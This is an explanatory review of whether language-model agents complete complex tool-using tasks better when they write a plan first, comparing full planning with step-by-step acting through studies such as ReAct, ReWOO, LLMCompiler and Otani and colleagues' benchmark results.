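# Natural-language plans before tool calls in language-model agents: do they improve complex task completion?

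## How a language model uses tools and where a written plan comes in

In work on AI agents, a natural-language plan is a list of steps that a language model writes in ordinary words before carrying them out. Before opening a traveller's calendar, an agent booking a trip might write that it will check the calendar, compare flights for the free dates and pay for the cheapest. Other agents skip the list and take one action, look at the result and choose the next. Testing whether a written plan makes an agent more likely to finish a complex task is harder than it sounds, mostly because "with a plan" and "without a plan" can each mean several things. Readers need some knowledge of how these agents work to tell which meanings an experiment compares.

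A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, which the program handles as a number. By itself, the model can only produce text. It can write "your flight is booked" when no airline has received a booking, and it can't look up a price that changed this morning.

Tools supply what is missing. A tool is an outside function that the model can ask to have run, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The developer describes each one to the model in a schema, which sets out the tool's arguments and their types. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses a tool named `get_weather` as an example. Its schema has two arguments: a location, which is a piece of text such as "Bogotá, Colombia", and units, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. If a user wants to know the weather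 in Paris, the model can reply with a tool call, a request that gives the tool's name and the arguments to use:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

The model's request is still only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model can't see the code behind a developer's tool. It has only the schema and any results returned so far, so a plan it writes at the very start is based on little more than a short description of each tool.

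### Once round the loop

A complex task usually takes many tool calls, so an agent runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from its instructions, the tool schemas and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

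Take the question "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?", which comes from Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* Suppose the agent has tools that find an entry in a database of facts, follow a relation from one entry to another, and compare two entries on some quantity. Four tool calls are enough:

1. Find the entry for Google.
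2. Find the entry for Instagram.
3. Follow the relation "parent company" from Instagram, which leads to Meta.
4. Compare Google and Meta by number of employees.

An agent that makes these calls one at a time runs the model five times, once for each call and once more for the answer. It can look up Google and Instagram in either order, or together, since many current models can request several calls in one reply. But it needs the Instagram entry before it can search for the parent company, and all the earlier results before it can make the comparison.

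Codex sends the accumulated conversation with each request, so a written plan stays in the model's input and can affect later steps. But every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one pass. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model then sees only as much of an early plan as that version keeps.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting, and calls the software around the model the "harness". In looser usage, "agent" means both together. The distinction matters because the harness can require a planning stage for every task, or the model can write a plan unprompted.

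### From chain of thought to reasoning models

Researchers were prompting models to write out their steps before there were language-model agents that use tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples into the prompt. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example spells out that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11, where an ordinary example would give only the answer. After a few such examples, the model writes its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a new problem. This method involves no tools, so if the model gets a fact wrong in an early step, it receives no outside information to correct it.

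ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", added the outside world in October 2022. The idea of Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, is easiest to see in their notation. Let $A$ be the set of actions an agent can take and $L$ the set of everything it could write in language. ReAct lets the agent choose from both:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An item from $L$ is a "thought". An action from $A$, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought returns no observation and only changes the context $c_t$, the record of the run up to step $t$. The agent adds the thought $\hat{a}_t$ to the end of that record, so the context becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. On question-answering tasks, the agent repeats a fixed cycle of thought, action and observation. On tasks with many small actions, such as text games, Yao and colleagues let the model write thoughts only where they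 seemed useful.

Later work treats ReAct as the standard case of step-by-step acting, in which an agent chooses one action at a time after seeing the last result. But a ReAct agent can use its thoughts to plan, as well as to pick a fact out of a search result, do arithmetic, or propose a different search after a failed one. The examples that Yao and colleagues wrote for the model include thoughts of the form "I need to search x, find y, then find z", which is a three-step plan. A step-by-step agent may therefore plan several steps ahead without having to follow the plan.

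Chain of thought and ReAct began as prompting methods. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer or act, whether or not the prompt contains examples. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the "reasoning tokens" that make up this text help the model plan, use tools and consider alternatives. The tokens take up room in the context window and customers pay for them, but OpenAI does not show them.

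### Three places for a plan

A plan can come before the first tool call. An early example is *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, March 2023), whose tools are other AI models, hosted on the website Hugging Face, for jobs such as describing a picture or detecting objects in it. ChatGPT turns the user's request into a complete list of tasks, chooses a model for each task, and writes a reply once all the models have run. Each entry in the list has fixed fields for the task's name, its number, the earlier tasks it depends on and its arguments, rather than a description in prose.

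Two months later, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt for the model to "devise a plan" in ordinary words and then carry it out step by step. Theаim was to stop models from leaving out steps, a common error when the prompt is only "Let's think step by step". The problems were arithmetic, common-sense questions and small symbol puzzles, and the model carried out the plan by writing more text, without tools. The earlier work, also a much-cited origin of planning first, used tools but had no prose plan.

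An agent can also write a plan between tool calls, after it has seen some results, as it does in ReAct. Codex formalizes this with a built-in tool named `update_plan`, whose only required argument is the plan. The model calls it the same way it calls a web search. Anthropic has offered a similar "think" tool for its Claude models, which lets the model check, in the middle of a long chain of calls, whether it has the information it needs. Unlike with `update_plan`, what the model writes there need not be a plan.

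Finally, the plan can be in reasoning that the user never sees, either before the first call or at any later point. OpenAI's reasoning models can reason between tool calls, and so can Claude, which can evaluate each tool result before choosing the next step, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Bolin shows a Codex request that sends the reasoning back to OpenAI's servers in encrypted form, along with the tool call and its result, so the plan may still guide the next call even though nobody outside OpenAI can read it.

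Hidden reasoning makes it harder to measure what a written plan adds. With an older model, experimenters could leave out the planning prompt and check the output to see whether the model had written a plan anyway. A reasoning model that isn't prompted to plan may still do so in its hidden reasoning. Experimenters can't always turn that reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, reject requests that set the reasoning effort to "none". For such models, comparing agents with and without written plans tests the effect of writing the plan down where the rest of the system can use it.

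The standard classification, in Huang, Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, divides the methods for breaking up a task into two groups. Decomposition-first methods, such as HuggingGPT and Plan-and-Solve, split the whole task into sub-tasks at the start. Interleaved methods, such as chain of thought and ReAct, work out one or two sub-tasks at a time. According to the survey, sub-tasks fixed at the start stay close to the original goal, but one bad step can make the whole attempt fail unless the agent has some way to revise. Interleaving lets the agent adapt to what the tools return, but over a long run it may drift away from what the user wanted. This account is sensible, but it covers only when the agent breaks up the task, not what the plan looks like or whether it is any good.

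### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A clean test of whether planning helps an agent would use the same model, tools and tasks, and change only whether the agent writes a plan. Such tests are hard to arrange. Yao and colleagues built an acting-only version of ReAct by deleting every thought from the examples in the prompt, which removed the arithmetic and the notes on search results along with the plans. Wang and colleagues compared their planning prompt with other prompts, including one that already asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the model in that comparison wrote out its reasoning under both prompts.

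An agent can plan every step before it runs the first tool, or it can choose one action at a time. Otani and colleagues compare these two approaches. For one group of their databases, the instructions to the two agents differ by a few words: one agent is told to generate "the entire plan" and the other "one action at a time". Both agents decide how to use the same tools, and neither really lacks planning. The researchers also define a plan narrowly, as a sequence of tool calls. The experiment can therefore provide evidence about when to plan, but not about whether a plan in English is useful.

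Then there is the form of the plan, ordinary language or a structured format. The numbered list for the Google and Instagram question above is a plan in ordinary language. With HuggingGPT's fields, and with made-up tool names, it would look roughly like this:

```
[{"task": "find",    "id": 0, "dep": [-1],   "args": {"name": "Google"}},
 {"task": "find",    "id": 1, "dep": [-1],   "args": {"name": "Instagram"}},
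 {"task": "follow",  "id": 2, "dep": [1],    "args": {"from": "output of 1", "relation": "parent company"}},
 {"task": "compare", "id": 3, "dep": [0, 2], "args": {"items": ["output of 0", "output of 2"], "by": "employees"}}]
```

The field `dep` lists the steps that must finish first, with -1 for none. A program can run this version directly if the names are right. With the English version, the model must still pick a tool for each step and fill in the arguments, which can go wrong even when the plan is sound. For example, the model may request `employees` when the database's schema uses the name `employee_counts`, and get nothing back. However, English can easily express an instruction such as "if there is no figure for Meta, look for its annual report", which has no obvious place in HuggingGPT's four fields.

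A plan can be clear and complete and still be bad. Suppose an agent plans to look up Google's employees, look up Instagram's employees and compare the two. It could carry out every step without error and still answer the wrong question, because the plan leaves out the parent company. Another plan might have the right logic but depend on a tool the agent doesn't have. Chen and colleagues regard early commitment to a plan that the agent cannot carry out as the central weakness of planning first. A plan's quality also depends on who wrote it. A self-written plan has whatever faults the model has, while a supplied plan, which a person or another system puts into the agent's instructions, can be much better or much worse than anything the agent would have written.

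An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. If agents finished equally many tasks with full plans and with step-by-step acting, an agent that did no planning might still do worse than both, or just as well. If a structured plan beat a prose plan, the agent might have lost some of the prose plan's content when turning it into tool calls, and the prose plan could still be better than no plan. If agents finished more tasks with plans written by experts, that would show that good plans help agents, but not whether agents can write such plans themselves.

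## How a plan is written, carried out and revised

In an agent that plans first, a planner writes the plan and an executor carries it out. They can be two different models or one model with two sets of instructions. Depending on the system, the plan is a few lines of advice or a list of tool calls that ordinary software can run without calling a model again.

### What the planner receives and what it writes

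*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the first arrangement. It is a benchmark of 485 questions that need several tool calls, with up to 11 tools such as Google search, historical weather and Python. The planner is given the date, descriptions of the tools and the question. It must write a bulleted list of high-level steps, naming the tool for each step and saying how to use it. It must not write any tool calls or try to answer the question.

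Take the question about Google and the parent company of Instagram. The three tools it needs are called `Find`, `Relate` and `SelectBetween` in the experiments of Otani and colleagues. A plan in ToolComp's style might read:

- Use `Find` to look up Google.
- Use `Find` to look up Instagram.
- Use `Relate` to get from Instagram to its parent company.
- Use `SelectBetween` to pick whichever of the two companies has more employees.

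The executor then receives the question, this plan, the tool descriptions and a record of the steps so far. It works in the ReAct format, and its instructions let it "slightly deviate" from the plan where necessary, so it also has to judge whether each line still makes sense after the latest result. When Nath and colleagues built the benchmark's reference solutions, human annotators checked and, if necessary, corrected each plan before the executor received it. Those solutions therefore don't show what a model can do with a plan it wrote alone.

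Otani and colleagues' planner writes tool calls instead of sentences. Its prompt contains the tool descriptions and ten solved examples, chosen because they resemble the question. The software restricts the model's output to real tool and argument names, so the planner can't invent a tool. It can still fill in a wrong value, such as a relation that the database doesn't have, or refer to the result of a step that isn't in the plan.

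### Planning with and without the tool list

Both of those planners have the tool list in view. A planner can also work from the question alone, as in the benchmark UltraTool, which asks for plans without a fixed toolset. For the example question, such a plan might be:

- Find out how many people Google employs.
- Find out which company owns Instagram.
- Find out how many people that company employs.
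- Compare the two numbers.

This plan describes what the task requires, whatever tools are available, so it could be carried out with a web search, a database or phone calls. It can also reveal that a tool is missing. But its steps don't match the three database tools one to one. `SelectBetween` reads the employee figures itself, so the executor has to merge three of the four steps into one call, after looking up the two companies. With other tools the mismatch could be worse, and a step might have no matching tool.

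A planner that sees the tool list can divide the task into steps that the tools can perform. But it may fit the plan to the tools and fail to answer the question. If `Relate` were missing, the planner might drop the parent company and compare Google with Instagram. A long list also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) added tools one at a time to agents answering questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Surplus tools hurt performance, although Google search helped for a while. The result covers a step-by-step agent as well as a planner, so it doesn't isolate the effect of giving a planner the list.

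Another way to tie plans to what is possible is to check each step after it is proposed. Chen and colleagues describe SayCan, an early robot system that weighted each step a language model proposed according to whether the robot could carry it out. ToolComp's prompt is a different compromise, in which the planner must name a tool for every step but leaves the arguments until there are results to base them on.

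### The two policies

Otani and colleagues describe an agent as a policy, written $\pi$. A policy takes in what the agent has so far and gives a probability to each thing it could do next. Let $q$ be the user's question, $a_t$ the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its result. Step-by-step acting chooses each call from the question and all the calls and results so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

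The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the call, so it may choose differently on another run. Full planning chooses the whole sequence of $T$ calls, $\mathcal{P}$, from the question alone:

$$\mathcal{P} = (a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$$

The software then runs the calls without going back to the model. If something goes wrong at call $k$, the model can write a new plan $\mathcal{P}'$ for the rest of the task, this time with the results in view:

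$$\mathcal{P}' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$$

When a full planner replans, it has the same information that a step-by-step agent would have at that point, so the two differ only in how often the model uses that information. Otani and colleagues therefore expected full planning to match step-by-step acting if it had a suitable trigger for replanning, and on their question-answering tasks it mostly did.

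ToolComp's arrangement fits neither policy. In the same notation, the planner first writes a prose plan $p \sim \pi(q)$, and the executor then chooses each call with the plan as an extra input:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, p, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The executor still reads every result, and nothing forces it to do what $p$ says.

### The example as a graph

A numbered list puts the steps in order, but it doesn't show which steps need which results. A dependency graph does. Each tool call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second needs the first one's result. The arrows can never lead back to where they started, so computer scientists call this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The Google and Instagram question gives a graph of four calls:

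```
a1: Find Google ------------------------------------+

|

v
a2: Find Instagram --> a3: Relate to parent --> a4: SelectBetween
                           company                  by employees
```

The two lookups can run at the same time, but the graph shows that the search for Google could just as well run alongside $a_3$.

Otani and colleagues measure the shape of such a graph with two numbers. Depth, $d$, is the number of calls in the longest chain in which each call needs the one before. Here the chain is $a_2 \to a_3 \to a_4$, so $d = 3$. Breadth, $b$, is the total number of calls divided by the depth:

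$$b = \frac{|V|}{d} = \frac{4}{3}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of calls in the graph. If every call takes the same time, breadth is also the largest speed-up that running calls in parallel can give. The four calls take four units of time one after another and three units with the two lookups together. A question about which of ten named companies has the most employees would need ten lookups and one comparison. It would have a depth of 2 and a breadth of 5.5, and there would be much more to gain.

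### Carrying one result into a later step

When the planner writes $a_3$, nobody has looked up Instagram yet, so there is no entry to put into the call. The planner writes a placeholder instead. In the notation of Otani and colleagues, `$1` stands for the output of step 1, with the count starting from 0. Slightly simplified, the full plan is:

```
$0 = Find("Google")
$1 = Find("Instagram")
$2 = Relate($1, "parent company")
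$3 = SelectBetween($0, $2, "number of employees", "greater")
```

ReWOO used this device in May 2023. For each step, its Planner writes a plain-language sentence, a tool call and a label such as `#E1`. A Worker runs the tools and stores each result under its label, and the result replaces the label in any later call. A Solver, which is another language-model call, reads the sentences and results and writes the answer. Performance improved when Xu and colleagues told the Solver to use this material "with caution". They think the Solver can partly make up for a bad plan or a failed search.

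ReWOO's main attraction was that it used fewer tokens than ReAct. On HotpotQA, with gpt-3.5-turbo, it used an average of 1,986 tokens per question, against 9,795 for ReAct, and answered 42.4% correctly, against 40.8%. Across six public benchmarks, it used 64% fewer tokens and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. However, some of these benchmarks hardly needed tools, so the experiments are better evidence about how to use tools with fewer tokens than about complex tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 80.6% when it answered directly, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

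In December 2023, *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompiler, which added parallel execution. Its planner writes a dependency graph with placeholders such as `$1`. A "task fetching unit" replaces the placeholders with real values and starts each call as soon as the results it needs have arrived. This is simple queueing and needs no language model. The planner can also pass on each call as soon as it writes it, so the first searches run while it is still writing the later steps.

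Kim and colleagues measured speeds up to 3.7 times ReAct's, with the largest gain on a film-recommendation task made up of independent searches. The speed-up was 1.8 times on HotpotQA questions that compare two things. Accuracy rose by up to about 9%. Part of the reason may be that ReAct sometimes repeated the same call or stopped early on partial results, so the accuracy gain need not come from better plans.

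Both ideas are still in use. Parallel tool calls, which OpenAI released at about the same time as LLMCompiler, are now routine. NVIDIA's *About ReWOO Agent* describes a developer toolkit that still uses ReWOO's three phases.

### Why repeated prompts cost tokens

A step-by-step agent pays for the tool descriptions again at every step, because they are part of the prompt that it re-sends. Xu and colleagues work out the cost, and their formula becomes simple if every step adds the same amount of text. Let $F$ be the tokens in the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions, tool descriptions, examples and question), $r$ the tokens that each step adds, and $k$ the number of times the model runs. The total input is then

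$$kF + r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

The first term is the fixed part, sent $k$ times. The second is the growing record of calls and results, and it rises roughly with the square of the number of steps.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose $F$ is 3,000 tokens, nearly all of it tool descriptions, and $r$ is 200. Acting step by step on the example question takes five model runs, which read 15,000 tokens for the fixed part and 2,000 for the record, or 17,000 in all. A full planner reads the 3,000 tokens once. A final run then writes the answer from the four results, about 800 tokens, without the tool descriptions. The total is about 3,800 tokens, and replanning once would still leave it under 8,000.

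A prose plan with a step-by-step executor saves nothing of the kind. It needs one extra run for the planner, and then the executor's prompt includes the plan every time. With a plan of 100 tokens, the illustrative total rises from 17,000 to 20,500. A plan of this type has to earn its cost by getting more tasks right. (The bill may grow more slowly than the token count, since many providers charge less for the repeated opening of a prompt.)

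### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that is good at every single step. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a task has ten steps, that each succeeds 95% of the time, and that all ten have to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The chance of completing the four calls in the example question would be about 81%. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time, and the ten-step task would succeed about 78% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because a wrong entry for Instagram spoils everything that depends on it, and a model that has misread a tool's description may make the same mistake at every step. The calculation still shows why an agent's ability to recover from errors matters so much.

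How much there is to repair depends on the shape of the plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for the average number of steps that one broken step puts in doubt, counting itself. For a plan of $n$ steps it is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The example has four such pairs: $a_4$ depends on each of the other three calls, and $a_3$ depends on $a_2$. With four steps, the average is 2. If the same four steps formed a single chain, it would be 2.5, and if none depended on another it would be 1. The difference grows with length. A chain of ten steps gives 5.5, while two separate chains of five give 3. These figures are upper limits, because if another search finds the same Instagram entry, the later steps can stay as they are.

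In Tewari's model, the agent should repair a plan when the damage is small, write a new one when it is large, and give up when even a new plan isn't worthwhile. Changing a plan also disrupts anyone who relies on it, such as a traveller who has already approved an itinerary. As writing a new plan comes to require almost no effort, this disruption becomes the only reason to keep an old one. The argument is mathematical, and Tewari checked it with calculations rather than by running agents. It also assumes that the agent can find out how bad the damage is.

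### What triggers a new plan

The simplest systems don't replan. According to NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent*, a failed tool call stops the run by default. The developer can choose to continue instead, which passes the error message to the next tool. In the example, `Relate` might then treat "entry not found" as a company name and search for its parent company.

Otani and colleagues replan when a call returns an error or nothing at all. Suppose that the database has no relation called "parent company" but does have one called "owned by". Step `$2` comes back empty, and the planner receives the steps so far with their results. It has to continue from there without repeating or changing any step that has already run:

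```
$3 = Relate($1, "owned by")
$4 = SelectBetween($0, $3, "number of employees", "greater")
```

An empty result may be correct, since the answer to a question can be "none", so the prompt also lets the planner continue with the original steps. The planner can replan up to eight times.

Other systems give the planner more freedom. The replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) lets the model either start again or continue from the last successful action. The model has to assess whether the old plan is worth saving before it writes the new one. Continuing avoids repeating completed steps, but an agent that chose the wrong website at the start will stay on it.

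An agent may also need a new plan when no call has failed. LLMCompiler can replan by design, for tasks where the results of earlier steps determine the next ones. The agent in *Ego2World* (2026), which works in simulated kitchens, replans after a failed action, but also when it hasn't observed an object it needs for a set number of steps. It then looks for the object again, because it may have moved. The trigger in *PreFlect* (2026) is broader, and the agent replans when progress stalls or when the conditions for the plan no longer hold. It first works out why the plan is failing, then writes a new one and checks it for risks. Noticing a stall takes judgement, so a model has to keep reading the results, which uses some of the tokens that planning first was meant to save.

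An agent that replans only on errors will miss many wrong results, because they don't look like errors. If the database holds a ten-year-old employee count for Meta, `SelectBetween` will run normally and may return the wrong company. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools and planted faults. Some tools returned an open error, such as "404", and others returned a well-formed but wrong result. Some faults disappeared on a second try and others were permanent. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when there was no other route.

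Even when the prompt warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from 81% of temporary faults that produced an explicit error, but from only about 28% of those that produced a plausible wrong result. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked and under 6% when a tool silently returned one wrong result. The warning raised the second figure to 28%. Newer models may well do better, but in the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues compared, recovery improved much more slowly with size than ordinary task completion did.

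These agents could read each result before choosing the next call, so seeing every result is not enough to catch a bad one. A full planner that replans only on errors is less able to catch one, because no model reads the result before the next call uses it.

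## Planning the whole task first compared with deciding one step at a time

An agent that works step by step reads each result before it acts again, which requires another run of the model each time. Otani and colleagues measured whether these extra runs lead to more correct answers. Their two agents differ in fewer ways than is usual in such comparisons, so the study is worth examining closely, though some of its numbers don't quite support its summary.

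### The experiment

The agents had to answer questions using a database or Wikipedia. Of the tasks, 929 came from KQA Pro, which covers part of the Wikidata database, and the agents had 27 tools for these, including `Find`, `Relate` and `SelectBetween`. Another 1,115 came from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, which all use the Freebase database and needed only seven tools. Each of the remaining 1,000 tasks consisted of one to five HotpotQA questions asked at once. For these, the agents had one tool to search Wikipedia and another to reason about the findings.

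The full planner replanned only if a call returned an error or nothing. Both agents had the same tool descriptions and worked examples, and could make up to 30 calls, with up to eight retries after failures. Four models, all from 2025, took both roles. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B are ordinary instruction-following models, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are reasoning models. Otani and colleagues ran each combination three times and had a language model mark the answers against reference answers.

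### Mostly a tie

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the full planner's figure first and the step-by-step agent's second.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
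| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

In 17 of these 20 comparisons, the two agents score within four percentage points of each other. Across all 20, the full-plan agent is ahead in 11 and the step-by-step agent in nine. In the three comparisons with larger gaps, Gemini-3-Flash scored 15.4 points lower on GrailQA and 17.2 points lower on GraphQ when acting step by step, while Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 points higher on HotpotQA that way. Otani and colleagues analyse Gemini's losses at length but don't explain Qwen's gain.

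Full plans lead by 1.6 points on average across all 20 comparisons, but step-by-step acting leads by 0.6 points when Gemini is excluded. Neither average is reliable, because removing a single model changes which approach leads.

Otani and colleagues report no statistical evidence that step-by-step acting has an advantage, but that claim is slightly too strong. Their regression, which accounts for differences between questions, finds a significant difference in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Three favor step-by-step acting (Qwen3-235B on KQA Pro and HotpotQA, and GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA), and three favor planning the whole task first. These results suggest that neither approach is consistently better. Showing that the two are equally good would require a different test, one that can rule out differences above a given size.

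### The token bill

Full plans used fewer input tokens than step-by-step decisions in every comparison. The savings were largest on KQA Pro, where a step-by-step agent has to re-send 27 tool descriptions at each step. There, GPT-5-mini used 21,144 input tokens per question with full plans and 97,239 step by step. On HotpotQA, which has only two tools, the step-by-step agents used 1.4 to 1.9 times as many input tokens as the full planners.

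Full plans did not consistently reduce output tokens. According to *As Expected?* (2026), a paper on making such agents cheaper, an agent that takes one action per model call has to start a new round of reasoning for every action. GPT-5-mini's results are consistent with this: on KQA Pro, it wrote 3,577 tokens per question step by step and 1,725 with full plans. Otani and colleagues write that Gemini-3-Flash also saved output tokens, but their figures show it writing more with full plans on all five sets of questions (for example, 542 tokens against 339 on KQA Pro). The two models without long reasoning did too. Gemini's counts may leave out its hidden reasoning, which would explain why they are so much smaller than GPT-5-mini's.

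Total token counts don't show the difference in cost, because providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini read 22,017 tokens and wrote 1,099 with full plans, compared with 31,737 and 223 when it acted step by step. Counting only input, acting step by step costs 44% more. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the difference falls to 24%. Discounts for repeated prompts would narrow it further. Full planning probably still costs less on tasks like these.

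### Deeper and wider questions

Step-by-step acting might still be worth its price on harder questions. To check, Otani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that are either right or wrong. It includes the depth of the question's graph (its longest chain of dependent calls) and its breadth (the number of calls divided by the depth). Leaving out some control terms, it is

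$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_d d^* + \beta_b b^* + \beta_s x + \beta_{ds}\, d^* x + \beta_{bs}\, b^* x$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, and $x$ is 1 for the step-by-step agent and 0 for the full planner. The asterisks mean that depth and breadth are in standard deviations, so one unit is a typical amount of variation among the questions.

The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so an agent that gets a question right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Adding one unit of depth multiplies the full planner's odds by $e^{\beta_d}$. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, $\beta_d$ is −0.646 and $e^{-0.646}$ is about 0.52, so the odds fall to about 2.1 to 1 and the success rate to 68%. For the step-by-step agent, the interaction term $\beta_{ds}$, which is −0.238, is added to $\beta_d$, so the same extra depth would lower its success rate from 80% to 62%.

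Greater depth significantly lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and data, and greater breadth did in 11. The interaction terms measure whether depth and breadth affected the two agents differently, and only seven of the 24 were significant. In six of those seven, accuracy fell more for the step-by-step agent. The exception was Qwen3-235B on KQA Pro, where breadth hurt the full planner much more. On these questions, checking results frequently mostly didn't help with long chains, where one would expect it to.

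### Less reliable tools, and agents that repeat themselves

The tools in the main experiment tolerated imprecise input. If an agent used a name that wasn't in the database's schema, software looked for similar names and a language model checked whether one of them was suitable. The Wikipedia tool read the ten best search results. In a second experiment, Otani and colleagues switched off the name matching and limited the search to one result.

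For the three models other than Gemini-3-Flash, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points with full plans and 3.3 points with step-by-step decisions. For Gemini-3-Flash, it fell by 3.6 points with full plans and 9.6 points step by step. Frequent monitoring therefore gave no general protection, but faults of this kind usually produce an empty result, which makes the full planner stop and replan. The experiment did not test plausible but wrong results, which should hurt a full planner most.

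Gemini's low accuracy when acting step by step seems to have come from repeating calls. In the main experiment, it repeated a call with the same arguments on 29.3% of GrailQA questions when acting step by step, and on 1.9% with full plans. On GraphQ, the figures were 35.8% and zero. Gemini was the least accurate of the four models on GrailQA when acting step by step but the most accurate with full plans, so it could clearly work out what the questions required.

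One task asked which director, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. The search tool was limited to one result and kept returning a Richard Schlesinger. The step-by-step agent asked about John Schlesinger's occupations, failed, and eventually repeated the same query. The full planner also failed, but it then wrote a new plan, moved on to Barbara Albert, and later tried a more specific search for "the English film director John Schlesinger".

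Otani and colleagues suggest that replanning only after failures gives the model fewer chances to make short-sighted retries, and that having to plan all the way to the answer pushes it to rethink its strategy. Both ideas are plausible, but a difference between the prompts may also explain the result. After a failure, the full planner received an instruction not to repeat any step it had already run, and a suggestion to change the arguments or try another tool. The step-by-step agent's prompt had no such instruction, although the search tool's error messages did include an instruction to try a different question or tool. Adding a sentence against repeating steps to the step-by-step agent's prompt might have prevented many of the loops. Until someone tests this, the 29.3% can't be attributed to step-by-step acting itself.

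Repeated calls also reduced accuracy less in some settings than in others. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini repeated a call in 39.5% of tasks when deciding one step at a time, compared with 6.3% when planning the whole task first, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

### How far the result reaches

The plans in this experiment were sequences of tool calls in JSON, so the results can't be carried over to agents that write a plan in English and then act on it one step at a time.

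The comparison also didn't include an agent that worked without a plan, so the tie can't show whether planning helped either agent. Even the step-by-step agent's reasoning summaries from the Schlesinger task contain a plan to check one director, then the other, and then compare them.

The interface may also have affected the results. The models wrote their calls as ordinary output in a fixed format. Otani and colleagues avoided the tool-calling interfaces that model providers offer because those don't suit full plans. This kept the comparison fair in one sense, but developers normally run step-by-step agents through those interfaces, and many models have been trained to use them. Gemini's loops might be rarer there, but the experiment didn't test this.

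The main limitation is the choice of tasks. Each database question came with a formal query that produces its answer, so a complete plan was certain to exist before the agent started. Solved examples of similar questions showed the agent what such a plan looks like. For HotpotQA, Otani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to screen out chained questions in which an early step might return several candidates to check one by one. This made the graphs easier to define, but it also removed questions whose later steps depend most on earlier results. They therefore limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and say that acting step by step may be better for exploratory ones.

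### Two earlier comparisons

In *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 882 tasks, each needing one to three of 33 tools for images, text and sound. One example is naming the garment in a photograph and then looking it up on Wikipedia. GPT-4 produced the right sequence of tools for 70.6% of tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once, and for 61.7% when it chose one tool at a time. GPT-3.5 did so for 59.6% and 19.3%, respectively. On 85 tasks where people judged the final results, GPT-4 scored 70.0% with full plans and 49.4% step by step.

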